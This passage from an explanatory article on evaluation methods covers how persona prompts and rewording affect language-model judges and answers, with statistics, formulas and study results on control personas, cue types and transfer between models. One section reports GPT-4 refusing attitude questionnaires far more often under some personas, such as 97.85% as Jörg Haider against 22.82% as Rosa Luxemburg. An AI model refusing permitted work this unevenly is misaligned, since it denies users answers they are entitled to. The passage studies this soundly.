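The last column shows whether the average loss on each task is significantly above 0.02, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues considered practically meaningful. They chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. The test groups judges by developer because judges from the same developer are not independent evidence. Seven of the 25 came from one developer, and models such as Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B share much of their training. Treating all judges as independent would have made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times smaller, and all four tasks would have passed. With the grouping, preference narrowly fails after correction for the four tests, and relevance clearly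 fails. Both average losses are above 0.02, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a true loss below it.

Judges differ widely in stability, which is hidden when results are averaged. On factuality, rewording the instruction changed 2% of Gemma 4 31B's verdicts and 20% of Magistral Small's, including repeat noise. A persona that changed 12% of verdicts would therefore exceed the effect of rewording for Gemma but not for Magistral. A researcher also can't assume that a larger model is more stable, because stability did not consistently increase with size among the three Qwen3 models.

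Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge's answers more room to vary than a yes/no question does. Most of the changed ratings moved by a single point. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average Δ shrank from −0.181 to −0.074, which is still the largest of the four but close to the value for factuality. For the same reason, a persona study that counts any change on a five-point scale will probably find high sensitivity to wording.

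The results also depend on the paired instructions calling for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both instructions in each pair allowed the same answers and did not reverse the question. But no independent person or model checked whether the instructions in each of the 40 pairs meant the same thing. If a judge applies "accurate" a little more strictly than "factually correct", some of the changed verdicts are reasonable responses to a slightly different question. The sample also contains no OpenAI models.

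### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting one agreement rate from another has the awkward effect of squaring the difference in verdict probabilities, which the formula for drift between days helps explain. If the probability of a "yes" verdict is *p* under one wording and *q* under the other, the expected value of Δ on an item is −(*p* − *q*)².

Suppose that rewording the refund prompt lowers the probability of "refund" on one complaint from 0.6 to 0.4. At temperature 0, without any other noise, the original wording always returns "refund" and the new one never does. Verdicts therefore always match on identical prompts and never match across wordings, so Δ is −1. At temperature 1, they match 52% of the time on identical prompts and 48% across wordings, so Δ is only −0.04. The wording has exactly the same influence on the token scores in both cases, but the extra noise at temperature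 1 hides nearly all of the sensitivity. Taking the majority verdict of 25 runs at temperature 1 recovers much of it, giving a Δ of about −0.48.

Bellibatlu and colleagues observed this in Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran the model directly and then inside an agent harness, software that passed it the items in batches of 50 and did not let the researchers set the temperature. On coherence, its agreement on identical prompts fell from 0.998 in the direct runs to 0.684 in the harness, and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. Because the first figure fell further, Δ, the difference between the two, shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. Anyone who looked only at Δ would have wrongly concluded that the harness made the judge more robust to wording.

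For this reason, the researchers do not interpret a result when a judge repeats its verdict on fewer than 90% of identical prompts. This excludes 11 of the 98 results, including one in which DeepSeek V4 Flash had a Δ of −0.002 on coherence but repeated its verdict only 63% of the time. With all judges included, the average loss on coherence would be smaller, at −0.158. The four overall conclusions are the same either way.

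Because a squared difference cannot be negative, Δ is expected to fall below zero whenever two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities. Researchers therefore learn little from evidence that Δ differs from zero, and more from comparing it with 0.02. The same arithmetic applies when a researcher subtracts repeat noise from a persona's flip rate. On a noisy judge, a small remainder may mean that the persona has little influence, or that noise has hidden its influence.

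### One question in five wordings

Camuffo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring probabilities instead of labels. They asked a model to choose, as an investor, between a children's clothing business and a sustainable clothing business. They worded the question five ways and ran each version 20 times. Replacing "likely to succeed" with "probable to succeed" shifted the probability of choosing the first business by 3.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Asking which business had "the greater likelihood of success" shifted it by 16.5 points. Moving the phrase about the investor's viewpoint to the end of the sentence gave a result that differed from the other four by 8.4 to 28.1 points.

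For the same pair of businesses, replacing the investor with the startup's founder moved the probability by 15.8 points, less than some of the rewordings had. Replacing the investor with an environmental activist moved it by 69.4 points, far more than any rewording. On this evidence, the activist role changed the judgment, but the difference between investor and founder could be due to wording.

However, these figures all come from a single pair of businesses, and the same rewordings might matter more or less for other pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested hundreds of items, but with only two wordings of each.

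Changes that leave the sentence alone can also matter. In one experiment, Zhu and Zhang had a model answer A or B to indicate whether a solution was correct, then swapped the meanings of the two letters. The median change in probability was only 2.3 percentage points, but the model's ranking of the four solutions to a task tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63 between the two versions. Random noise would have produced a correlation near zero, so the letters influenced the result.

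### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers, according to a summary by Bellibatlu and colleagues. Some researchers compare the probabilities of fixed answer texts, and others require an exact match with a reference answer. If the reference is "12 March" and a reworded prompt leads the model to write "March 12th", an exact-match program records an error even though the answer has not changed. When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, scores varied less between prompts.

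Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this finding concerns models taking a test, whereas they study models that mark the answers. If a judge removes the variation caused by rigid scoring, researchers need to know how much variation the judge adds. Bellibatlu and colleagues also argue that their results do not depend on interpreting free text, because each judge had to choose from a small fixed set of labels.

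This reply is convincing for coherence, where no judge returned an unusable answer on more than 1% of attempts, so the ratings really did change. It is less convincing for relevance, where 9% of Gemma 4 31B's outputs were malformed, so a wording that only disrupted the format could have lowered agreement. The coherence results also give Hua and colleagues some indirect support, since merging five ratings into two removed more than half of the measured sensitivity without changing the judges' outputs.

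The objection applies more strongly to Camuffo and colleagues' rewording experiment because they measured label probabilities, which can shift without changing any verdict.

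## What should a persona be compared with?

So far the analyst has compared the lawyer persona with the plain prompt, a rerun of it and a reworded instruction. None of those prompts gives the model a role. The lawyer prompt does, and it is also one sentence longer. Researchers use five kinds of comparison to separate the lawyer from these side effects:

| Comparison | Example | Explanation it can rule out |
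|---|---|---|
| No persona | The plain prompt | The model would have given the same verdicts anyway |
| Paraphrases of a neutral persona | "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a supportive aide" | Any role would have done the same |
| Paraphrases of the same persona | "You represent consumers in disputes with retailers" | The effect belongs to one description of the lawyer |
| A persona with an irrelevant detail | "Your favorite color is green" | Any personal detail would have done the same |
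| Text of equal length with no persona | Two facts about Antarctica | Any extra text would have done the same |

### No persona

In practice, the comparison with the plain prompt matters most because that prompt is what the company would otherwise use. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve a model's performance and found that some did not make this comparison. Without it, a researcher can rank personas against one another but cannot tell whether any of them helped.

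A persona can appear to add expertise if it is not compared with a prompt that has no persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked both kinds of prompt on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. On the health questions, the prompt with no persona beat all 11 healthcare personas, such as "surgeon" and "nurse", even though those personas ranked higher on average there than on the whole test. The psychologist persona did come first on the psychology questions, two places above no persona, but it came 56th on the whole test, where no persona came first.

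Comparing a lawyer persona with no persona also cannot separate the effect of being a lawyer from the effect of having any role. When Luz de Araujo and Roth asked GPT-3.5 to rate how racist some tweets were, it gave higher ratings with neutral "helpful assistant" personas than with no persona. If they had compared only a psychologist persona with no persona, they might have attributed a shift to psychology that an assistant persona also produces.

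### Thirty versions of "helpful assistant"

Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore introduced a set of control personas. They asked GPT-4 for 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" and got phrases such as "useful helper", "proficient sidekick" and "dependable underling". They assumed these all mean the same thing, so any differences in results between them would measure sensitivity to wording.

They ran the 30 control personas, 162 ordinary personas and a prompt with no persona on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral, Zephyr, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma. These models were current in early 2024 and are far weaker than today's, so the effect sizes may no longer hold. For each combination of model, persona and item, they took a single response with greedy decoding, equivalent to temperature 0, which produced about 90 million responses in total.

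Three of the five datasets have right answers: 817 TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions, about 14,000 MMLU questions, and about 58,000 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The fourth consists of questionnaires on seven attitudes, such as altruism and racist beliefs. The fifth contains 626 tweets to rate for offensiveness and racism.

The largest accuracy gap was 38.56 percentage points, on TruthfulQA, where GPT-3.5 did best as an "asexual person" and worst as a "person with fascism ideology". Averaged over the three datasets with right answers, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4, the smallest gap of the seven models. On BBQ, the share of "unknown" answers varied between personas by 45.67 points for GPT-3.5 and 9.19 for GPT-4. Refusals may account for part of the accuracy gaps, since the fascist persona had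 the highest refusal rate of any ideology.

The control personas varied less than the ordinary personas in every evaluation, and most of their scores were close to those of the prompt with no persona. Some of this difference is expected because there were more ordinary personas, and the extremes of 162 draws from a normal distribution are on average about 30% further apart than the extremes of 30. But the ordinary personas also had higher variance on every attitude in every model, and variance does not grow with the number of personas.

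Luz de Araujo and Roth counted a category of personas, such as race or gender, as treated unequally if its refusal rates had a higher standard deviation than those of the control personas. Ideologies, political figures and specific professions met this standard in all seven models. Four of the 12 categories met it in GPT-4, and all 12 did in Mistral 7B.

This standard is lenient, because a category with the same true spread as the controls would still meet it nearly half the time. Chance alone could therefore produce GPT-4's 4 out of 12. Some differences between individual personas are much too large to be explained by chance. On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% of the time as the Austrian politician Jörg Haider, although the reason it gave, that it could not answer as a real person, applied equally to both.

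### What a significant difference between personas establishes

For the datasets with right answers, Luz de Araujo and Roth used Cochran's Q, a test of whether several conditions have the same success rate on the same items. Let *k* be the number of prompts, *C*ⱼ the number of items that prompt *j* gets right, *C̄* the average of these totals, and *R*ᵢ the number of prompts that get item *i* right. Then

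$$Q = \frac{k(k-1)\sum_j (C_j - \bar{C})^2}{\sum_i R_i (k - R_i)}$$

Q is large when the totals differ by more than we would expect if each item-level change were equally likely to go in either direction. With two prompts, it reduces to (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of items that changed in each direction.

In the refund example, rewording the instruction changed 100 verdicts. Suppose 65 changed to "refund" and 35 to "no refund". Q is then 30²/100 = 9 (p = 0.003), so the test rejects the hypothesis of equal refund rates, although neither prompt contains a persona. If the changes had split 50–50, Q would have been 0, even though 100 customers would still have received a different decision.

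A significant Q therefore shows that at least one prompt has a different success rate, but not that the persona's identity caused the difference. With enough items, even a tiny difference can be significant. If the results of two prompts differed on 2% of the 58,000 BBQ questions, a difference in accuracy of only 0.12 percentage points would be significant (p = 0.04).

This happened in the attitude results. The questionnaire answers are on a scale, so the researchers used Friedman's test, which compares rankings instead of success rates. Seven models and seven attitudes gave 49 tests for each set of personas. The ordinary personas differed significantly in 44 of them and the control personas in 35. Going by p-values alone, control personas such as "useful helper" and "dependable underling" would seem to have different attitudes too.

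The difference in spread is better evidence that identity has an effect, but only if the control personas vary as much in wording as the ordinary ones, which they probably don't. The controls are nearly all short job descriptions, while the ordinary personas include "Anastasia from Russia", "Fidel Castro" and "person with musculoskeletal disorders". "Helpful assistant" is also close to the role that developers train chat models to play, which may be why rewording it changed little. Other personas may be more sensitive to rewording.

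There is also a bias in the opposite direction. An "underling" and a "competent second-in-command" differ in status, so some of the variation among the controls may come from differences in meaning, which would make the controls too strict a standard. Nobody has measured either bias, so we can't say which is larger.

Comparing personas whose descriptions have the same sentence structure avoids much of this problem. "Person of atheism belief" has the same structure as "person of Islam belief" and five other religious descriptions. The atheist persona beat all the religious ones on TruthfulQA and was among the ten most accurate personas in all seven models. On MMLU, the descriptions of personas with high school, college and graduate education were nearly identical apart from the education level, and average accuracy rose with each level. These patterns are hard to attribute to incidental phrasing.

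### Two descriptions of the same persona

The 162 personas include some near-synonyms. Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of the time as a "black person" but only 3.00% as an "african american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused three times as often when assigned "homosexual person" as when assigned "gay person". Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that "black" and "African American" do not refer to exactly the same people, but Gemma's gap of almost 26 points between the two terms is much larger than the gap between "black person" and "white person" averaged over all seven models (9.02% against 4.31%). An auditor who tested only one of the two terms on Gemma could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how differently it treats Black people.

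Other effects hold up better. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares the advice models give when told to act as a native speaker of a language with the advice they write in that language. The test used 100 prompts, 12 languages, two models and three descriptions of the speaker. Under all three descriptions, models were more likely to choose confrontation and less likely to choose redirection with the persona than when writing in the language. Of 17 measures of language, 14 kept the same direction across the descriptions, and the other three had not differed significantly to begin with. The size of the effects varied with the description. However, this was a mild test of rewording, because the alternative descriptions only added that the speaker "grew up using" or "currently use[s]" the language.

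### Irrelevant details

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured how personas irrelevant to the task affect performance. They tested nine open-weight models at temperature 0 on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each irrelevant persona gave the model either one of 12 names, as in "Your name is Gustavo", or one of six favourite colours. For each model and task, they compared the worst-performing name and the worst-performing colour each with no persona.

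The worst case differed significantly from no persona on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. These figures overstate how often a name matters, because the worst of 12 names will usually fall below the baseline by chance. But the researchers also fitted a regression to all the irrelevant personas, not only the worst, and again found a significant drop in performance. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

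The refund analyst can compare the lawyer persona with an irrelevant one. If "Your name is Gustavo" changed 110 verdicts, the lawyer persona's 120 would be weak evidence that legal expertise matters. The analyst still needs the plain prompt as a baseline, though. In the regression, experts tailored to each question performed better than no persona, and personas with names and colours performed worse. Comparing an expert only with Gustavo would add these two differences together and exaggerate the benefit of expertise.

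An instruction also cannot replace the control. Telling models in the prompt that irrelevant attributes should not influence their answers did not improve robustness overall. It moved performance with irrelevant personas closer to the baseline only in the two largest models, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters.

Whether a persona detail is irrelevant also depends on the task. Names such as Fatima and Gustavo suggest a gender and a country of origin. The names should not matter in algebra, but their effect on a refund decision might be the bias an auditor is looking for, so a favourite colour is a safer control there.

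### Extra text without a persona

A long persona is hard to compare with no persona because removing it also makes the prompt much shorter. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) had models play people seeking advice, each with a detailed personality profile. For what the paper calls a placebo control, the researchers removed the profile and kept every demographic detail identical, byte for byte. This separates personality from demographics, but it also cut the prompt from 6,243 to 1,723 characters, so any difference could come from the personality or from the shorter prompt. Replacing the profile with unrelated text of the same length would help to separate the two effects.

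Sturgeon and colleagues used such a replacement in their study of what models represent as true. Their neutral questions and answers had the same chat format and length as the biographical ones. On Llama, facts from other personas' biographies produced about three-quarters of the matching biography's protection gap. Only the remaining quarter (significant at p < 0.001) depends on who the persona is. If they had compared the matching biography with an empty prompt, they would have attributed the whole gap to the persona's identity. The proportions are rough because the probe worked poorly where they took these measurements.

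On Qwen, neither neutral text reproduced the biography's positive gap, but one produced a larger gap in the opposite direction. Any single neutral text may have its own effect, so researchers should use more than one.

### Does the effect follow the trait or its name?

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether a persona works through its meaning or through particular words. They described a risk-seeking user in several ways and asked five open-weight models to choose on the user's behalf. Some choices involved risk, and others were about style, such as plain or striking wallpaper.

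The paraphrase avoided the word "risk" and described someone comfortable with uncertainty. Another version called the trait "DAX-7" and explained it only through examples, such as choosing variable investments over predictable ones. A third version stated that DAX-7 applied only to choices with uncertain outcomes. The control was a code, "ZIV-4", which the prompt described as having no behavioural meaning.

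| Description of the user | Shift on 18 risk questions | Shift on 94 style questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk-seeking" | 15.48 | 9.06 |
| Paraphrase | 15.71 | 8.17 |
| Invented name with examples | 17.50 | 9.13 |
| Invented name limited to uncertain outcomes | 9.38 | 1.32 |
| Meaningless code | 1.64 | 1.59 |

The figures are average changes in log-odds towards the riskier or more striking option, compared with a prompt that gave no preferences. A shift of 9 would turn an even choice into a near certainty. The invented name had about the same effect as the familiar label, so the effect must come from the behaviour described and not from the word "risk-seeking". An analyst could test the lawyer persona the same way, by describing how a lawyer decides without naming the profession.

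A control of this kind can fail if it also shifts the answers. In a follow-up on three hosted models, Ren and colleagues gave the control name an unrelated rule, to prefer options with short names near the top of the list. The rule moved answers towards the plainer options by 0.80, almost as much as the invented risk trait moved them towards the striking ones (0.89), so this control could not serve as a neutral baseline.

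### Effects on unrelated questions

The table also shows that a persona defined by risk changed choices about style. Ren and colleagues found the same in all eight hosted models they tested, including GPT-5.5. The risk-seeking persona raised the share of striking choices on 16 style questions by an average of 43 percentage points (range 10 to 80). Not every persona has this effect. On a seven-point scale, two of the models gave ratings outside the middle band 99% of the time for a risk-seeking user, but only 12% for a punctual or detail-oriented one.

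Such a shift can be reasonable. If a prompt includes nothing about the user's taste in colour, a model may guess that a risk-taker prefers a tangerine phone case to a pewter one. Ren and colleagues therefore added a sentence stating that the user had either a definite colour preference or none. They measured how much the probability of choosing tangerine differed between a high-risk and a low-risk user, and counted a difference of more than 0.15 as a failure. They used 477 constructed scenarios about colour and sound, with rules that made risk or patience irrelevant to the answer.

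When the prompt stated a definite preference, at most 3.6% of scenarios failed in any of the five open-weight models. When it stated that the user had no preference, 37.7% to 76.3% failed, depending on the model. A definite preference prevents most failures by dictating the answer, so the low failure rate does not show that a model can keep an unrelated trait out of a decision.

This can distort the effect that a researcher wants to measure. In 60 choices between two investment funds, the prompt stated that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, a high-risk user was 95.0 percentage points more likely to choose it than a low-risk user. When the colours were swapped, the difference fell to 69.5 points. This 25.5-point gap is an average across five models, two of which showed almost no gap. Using both colour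 arrangements equally often cancels the bias in one direction, but in four models the risk effect was still below 90% of its size without colours.

Asking the model about the persona would not have revealed the problem. Two of the models with large gaps correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference. Researchers need to include some questions that the persona should not affect and check the answers to those questions.

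### When the baseline leaves no room for an effect

In the same study, the baseline hid the effect of a "cautious" persona, which appeared to change nothing on the style questions in any of the eight hosted models. The baseline profile already described a user who "prefers low-risk, safe options" and is "security-conscious". On 30 risk questions, every model chose the safe option every time under this baseline, so the cautious persona could not make their choices any safer.

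Ren and colleagues then tested six open-weight models on colour choices, with and without the two clauses about safety. The cautious persona lowered the share of vivid choices by 10 to 46 percentage points without the clauses, but by no more than about 2 points with them. In the refund example, if the model granted 98% of refunds under the plain prompt, even a very generous lawyer persona could add only 2 points.

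### A minimum set of conditions

For the lawyer persona, a reasonable minimum is:

- **The plain prompt, run twice.** It shows what the company would get without a persona, how much verdicts change by chance, and whether they have room to move in both directions.
- **Three descriptions of the lawyer.** They show whether the effect depends on one choice of words.
- **Three neutral personas, each matched to one of the lawyer descriptions in length and structure.** "You represent consumers in disputes with retailers" could be paired with "You assist colleagues in offices with paperwork". Matching gives both sets similar variety in wording, which the "helpful assistant" paraphrases probably lacked, and equal numbers make their ranges comparable.
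- **Two personas with irrelevant details.** They show how far verdicts move in response to any personal information. Two are better than one because a supposedly irrelevant detail may have an effect of its own.
- **Some questions that the lawyer should not affect**, such as whether the customer gave an order number, asked under every prompt. They show whether the persona changes more than the judgment it is meant to change.

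The matched neutral personas also control for length, so a one-sentence persona needs no separate filler text, though a persona of several paragraphs does, preferably two different fillers. If the lawyer persona appears to have no effect, the analyst will also need a positive control, which is a change that should alter the verdicts.

With 1,000 complaints, these ten runs require 10,000 verdicts, plus those on the unrelated questions. If the budget is smaller, judging fewer complaints under all ten prompts is better than dropping the neutral personas. Without those personas the comparison is ambiguous, and judging more complaints would make it more precise without resolving the ambiguity.

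## Does the effect survive another description, format or model?

The ten runs planned for the lawyer persona all use the same model and the same way of asking for a decision. If they show the effect, the analyst will know that the persona raises refunds under those conditions. But the company may switch models next year, ask for a score instead of a label, or replace the one-line persona with a page of background. An effect transfers if it recurs after such a change.

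Individual verdicts will change anyway, because rewording an instruction can alter them even when no prompt contains a persona. The effect transfers only if the difference between the personas persists.

### Six ways of conveying the same user

Weeber and colleagues tested whether persona effects transfer between cues. They gave seven models 1,666 questions under each of ten personas, which differed in gender, age or ethnicity. Most were requests for advice or a judgment on matters such as whether to go to the emergency room, what salary to ask for or who was at fault in a Reddit dispute.

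Four of the six cues stated the attribute or gave a typical name, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The other two placed an earlier conversation before the question, either from a real member of the group or from a language model imitating one. The researchers used five versions of each cue and collected three responses to every prompt, for a total of 10,530,786 responses.

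The choice of cue can matter even though the correlations between cues were 0.91 to 0.96, because these correlations mostly reflect differences between questions. Suppose the share of "yes" answers varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. One cue raises it by 2 points for one group and lowers it by 2 for another, and a second cue does the opposite. The correlation between the cues is still 0.99, although the 4-point gap between the groups has reversed.

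The gaps between groups depended heavily on the cue. In the table, an asterisk marks p < 0.01, and each heading is one example of the cue's wording.

| Gap between groups | "The user is…" | "I am…" | Human conversation | Model-written conversation | "The user's name is…" | "My name is…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Reddit's verdict, White minus Black (points) | +1.1* | +4.0* | −1.2* | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
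| Told to seek medical care, Black minus White (points) | +5.3* | +8.9* | +1.3* | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Told to seek medical care, 55+ minus 18–34 (points) | +10.5* | +13.1* | +0.3 | −1.6* | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Recommended salary, 55+ minus 18–34 | +$5,286* | +$7,849* | −$177 | +$276 | +$78 | +$58 |

Stating the attribute in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute. Human conversations did so in nine, and a name in the system prompt did so in one. Another cue produced exactly the same set of significant differences as the conversations in only two of those nine.

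The ethnic gap in medical advice had the same direction under three cues but was about seven times as large with "I am" as with human conversations. The salary gap appeared only when the prompt stated the user's age. In the Reddit disputes, the gap between White and Black users reversed when human conversations replaced explicit statements.

That reversal is weaker evidence than its statistical significance suggests. Each persona had only five human conversations, and Weeber and colleagues did not control their topics, which may account for the 1.2 points. Their test also treated about 52,500 verdicts per persona as independent observations, although these came from five conversations, seven models and 500 disputes. The researchers argue that uncontrolled influences only strengthen the case against relying on one cue. This is sound advice for auditors, but it doesn't establish that models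 treat ethnicity in opposite ways.

A gap can also vanish because the new cue fails to convey the persona. For non-binary users, the researchers chose names that are equally common among men and women, but such names are weak evidence that someone is non-binary. Models agreed with Reddit 4.1 points less often for users who said they were non-binary than for users who said they were women. With names, the gap was at most 0.4 points in either direction.

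Weeber and colleagues suggest that models do not link names or conversations to their internal representations of the stated attributes. They also suspect that a model may treat an explicit statement of those attributes as a request for a tailored answer.

### A new phrase or a new kind of cue?

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) separates changes in wording from changes in how a prompt introduces the persona. From a review of 47 papers, the researchers identified three common ways to assign a role. A prompt can instruct the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask about someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or imitate an interview in which the persona has already stated their gender and ethnicity.

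The researchers combined each of these with three ways to convey identity: an ordinary description, survey-style labels, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". Each of the nine resulting prompt types had two phrasings, for example "You are a" and "Act as a".

Five open-weight models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups. For each group, Lutz and colleagues counted the words that appeared significantly more often in its texts than in those by White or male personas. They used the standard deviation of these counts across groups to measure how unequally a model portrayed the groups.

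Using surnames instead of ordinary descriptions reduced this measure by 3.2 to 11.4 words, depending on the model. Using interviews instead of direct instructions reduced it by 2.6 to 10.0 words. All these reductions were significant. Switching to the second phrasing changed it by only 0.2 to 1.0 words, and the change was not significant in any model. Two phrasings are too few to show that wording never matters, but here the kind of prompt mattered much more than the phrasing.

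The most extreme difference was in language. Although every prompt was in English, Gemma 3 27B wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions in another language when the prompt directly described it as Hispanic. The share was 69.5% with the third-person version and zero with surnames or an interview.

Survey answers, which are closer to verdicts, appear to have depended less on the prompt. Lutz and colleagues measured how far each model's answers to 100 opinion questions were from those of Americans in the same group. For OLMo 2 7B, the model closest to the human answers, the average distance was 0.12 for two of the interview types and 0.14 for the other seven, compared with 0.25 for random answers. However, two prompts can produce answers that are equally far from the human answers in different directions, so similar distances do not prove that the opinions were similar.

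Models sometimes inferred a different identity from a surname than the researchers intended. The researchers used Jeanbaptiste as a surname associated with Black Americans, but one model described a person with that name as a history enthusiast from Paris.

### Forty-eight ways to run the same test

Guerra-Solano and Li varied the format of the test as well as the persona's description. They asked five small models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 conditions, including "a human" and no persona at all. They used 48 settings, which combined four ways of introducing the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. Some question formats asked for the answer alone and others for an explanation first, with or without a reminder to consider the persona.

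They measured instability in three ways. Let *P* be the set of personas, *S* the set of settings and Acc(*p*, *s*) the accuracy of persona *p* in setting *s*. Accuracy instability is the average difference in a persona's accuracy between two settings:

$$I_A = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{1}{\binom{|S|}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\mathrm{Acc}(p,s_i)-\mathrm{Acc}(p,s_j)\right|$$

Outcome instability measures how much the personas' ranking changes. If *R*(*p*, *s*) is a persona's rank and *w*ₛ is the standard deviation of the personas' accuracies in setting *s*, then

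$$I_O = \bar{w}\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathrm{SD}_w\big[R(p,s)\big]$$

The weights make a ranking count for less when the personas scored almost the same. Multiplying by the average weight also shrinks the result for a model whose personas generally scored close together, so the result can't be read as a number of places in the ranking.

Question-level instability starts from *C*(*p*, *s*), the set of questions that a persona gets right in one setting. It is the share of questions answered correctly in at least one setting but not in all of them:

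$$I_Q = 1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{\left|\bigcap_{s} C(p,s)\right|}{\left|\bigcup_{s} C(p,s)\right|}$$

| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability (points) | Outcome instability | Question-level instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% |
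| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% |

Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy typically differed by only 1 point between settings, but of the questions it answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered 57.7% incorrectly in at least one other.

The question-level figures make the problem look worse than it is, because a single failure in 48 attempts counts against a question. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each question right in each setting, the measure would be about 91% with 48 settings and 46% with 12. Guerra-Solano and Li found that the figure for Qwen2.5 14B fell from 52.8% to 32.1% when they used only 12 settings. Repeat noise also raises the figures, since two of the three temperatures involve random sampling.

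The researchers compared two settings to see whether a study's conclusion would change. One gave only the persona's name, asked for the answer alone and used temperature 0. The other told the model to adopt the persona's identity, asked for an explanation that took the persona into account, and used temperature 1. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best and worst personas differed between the two settings, and the other four models showed similar patterns.

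The winner may have changed because there was little real difference between the leading personas. If all 41 conditions were equally good, the same one would come first in both settings only about 2% of the time, so a new winner does not mean that the personas' effects reversed.

The instability also seems to depend little on who the persona is. Guerra-Solano and Li found similar levels of it for demographic and occupational personas, and the format of the question affected it more than the wording of the persona or the temperature did.

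### Can one model's persona effects predict another's?

A ranking's top and bottom are a small part of the evidence. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested whether the whole pattern of effects transfers. They varied 57 attributes, from religious belief to sleep quality, one at a time. Each prompt contained a short statement such as "You accept moderate risk" and a choice between options A and B. The persona effect is the change in log-odds when the attribute changes from one value to another:

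$$d = \ln\frac{p(A \mid v_1)}{p(B \mid v_1)} - \ln\frac{p(A \mid v_2)}{p(B \mid v_2)}$$

The researchers used seven pairs of checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. One checkpoint in each pair was a base model, trained only to predict text. The other was the same model after further training to follow instructions. All had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers fitted their predictions on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, using the score

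$$Q^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (d-\hat d)^2}{\sum d^2}$$

where *d̂* is the predicted effect and the sums are weighted to balance attributes and tasks. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting that personas have no effect.

The most direct test used one trained model's persona effects, all multiplied by a single fitted number, to predict another's. The median score was 0.47, and scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.70. Persona effects are therefore partly shared between models, but much of the pattern is not. The highest score came from predicting Llama 3.1's effects from those of Tülu 3, which has the same base model.

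Zhou and colleagues then studied how training changes persona effects. They use "gain" to mean the factor by which training multiplies an effect. If every attribute had the same gain, training would only make a model more or less responsive to personas in general. In OLMo 3, instruction training strengthened the persona effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

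Giving each combination its own gain, instead of one shared gain, raised OLMo 3's score by 0.031 on new questions that were not used in the fitting. The improvement is modest and reduces the typical prediction error by about 4%. Because it held on new questions, the gains describe something regular about the model.

Even when rescaled to fit OLMo 3, gains borrowed from the other six pairs made predictions 1.8 points worse on average than one shared gain did. Borrowed gains did worse than a shared gain in 40 of the 42 possible transfers between pairs, and significantly worse in 29. A more flexible method that could weaken or ignore the borrowed pattern removed the significant losses, but its median improvement was only 0.03 points.

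The researchers call persona effects "predictable without being portable" because a pattern can hold for new questions to one model and still be useless for another model. The evidence is clearest for OLMo 3. In most of the other models, separate gains added too little to show whether a pattern borrowed from another model worked less well.

### The cost of rewording

The effects transferred better to a new wording on the same model. Zhou and colleagues replaced "Which option would you choose?" with a request for "the respondent's selection", and changed the labels around the persona and the question. They then used the effects under the old wording to predict those under the new one. The table gives *Q*² for six trained models.

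| Model | Old effects reused unchanged | One multiplier fitted | A multiplier for each attribute and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

With one fitted multiplier, the scores range from 0.70 to 0.82, compared with the median of 0.47 between models. In Qwen3, rewording largely preserved the pattern across attributes but changed the strength of the effects so much that the old measurements predicted little until the researchers rescaled them. An analyst who compared only the size of one effect before and after rewording might have concluded that it failed to replicate.

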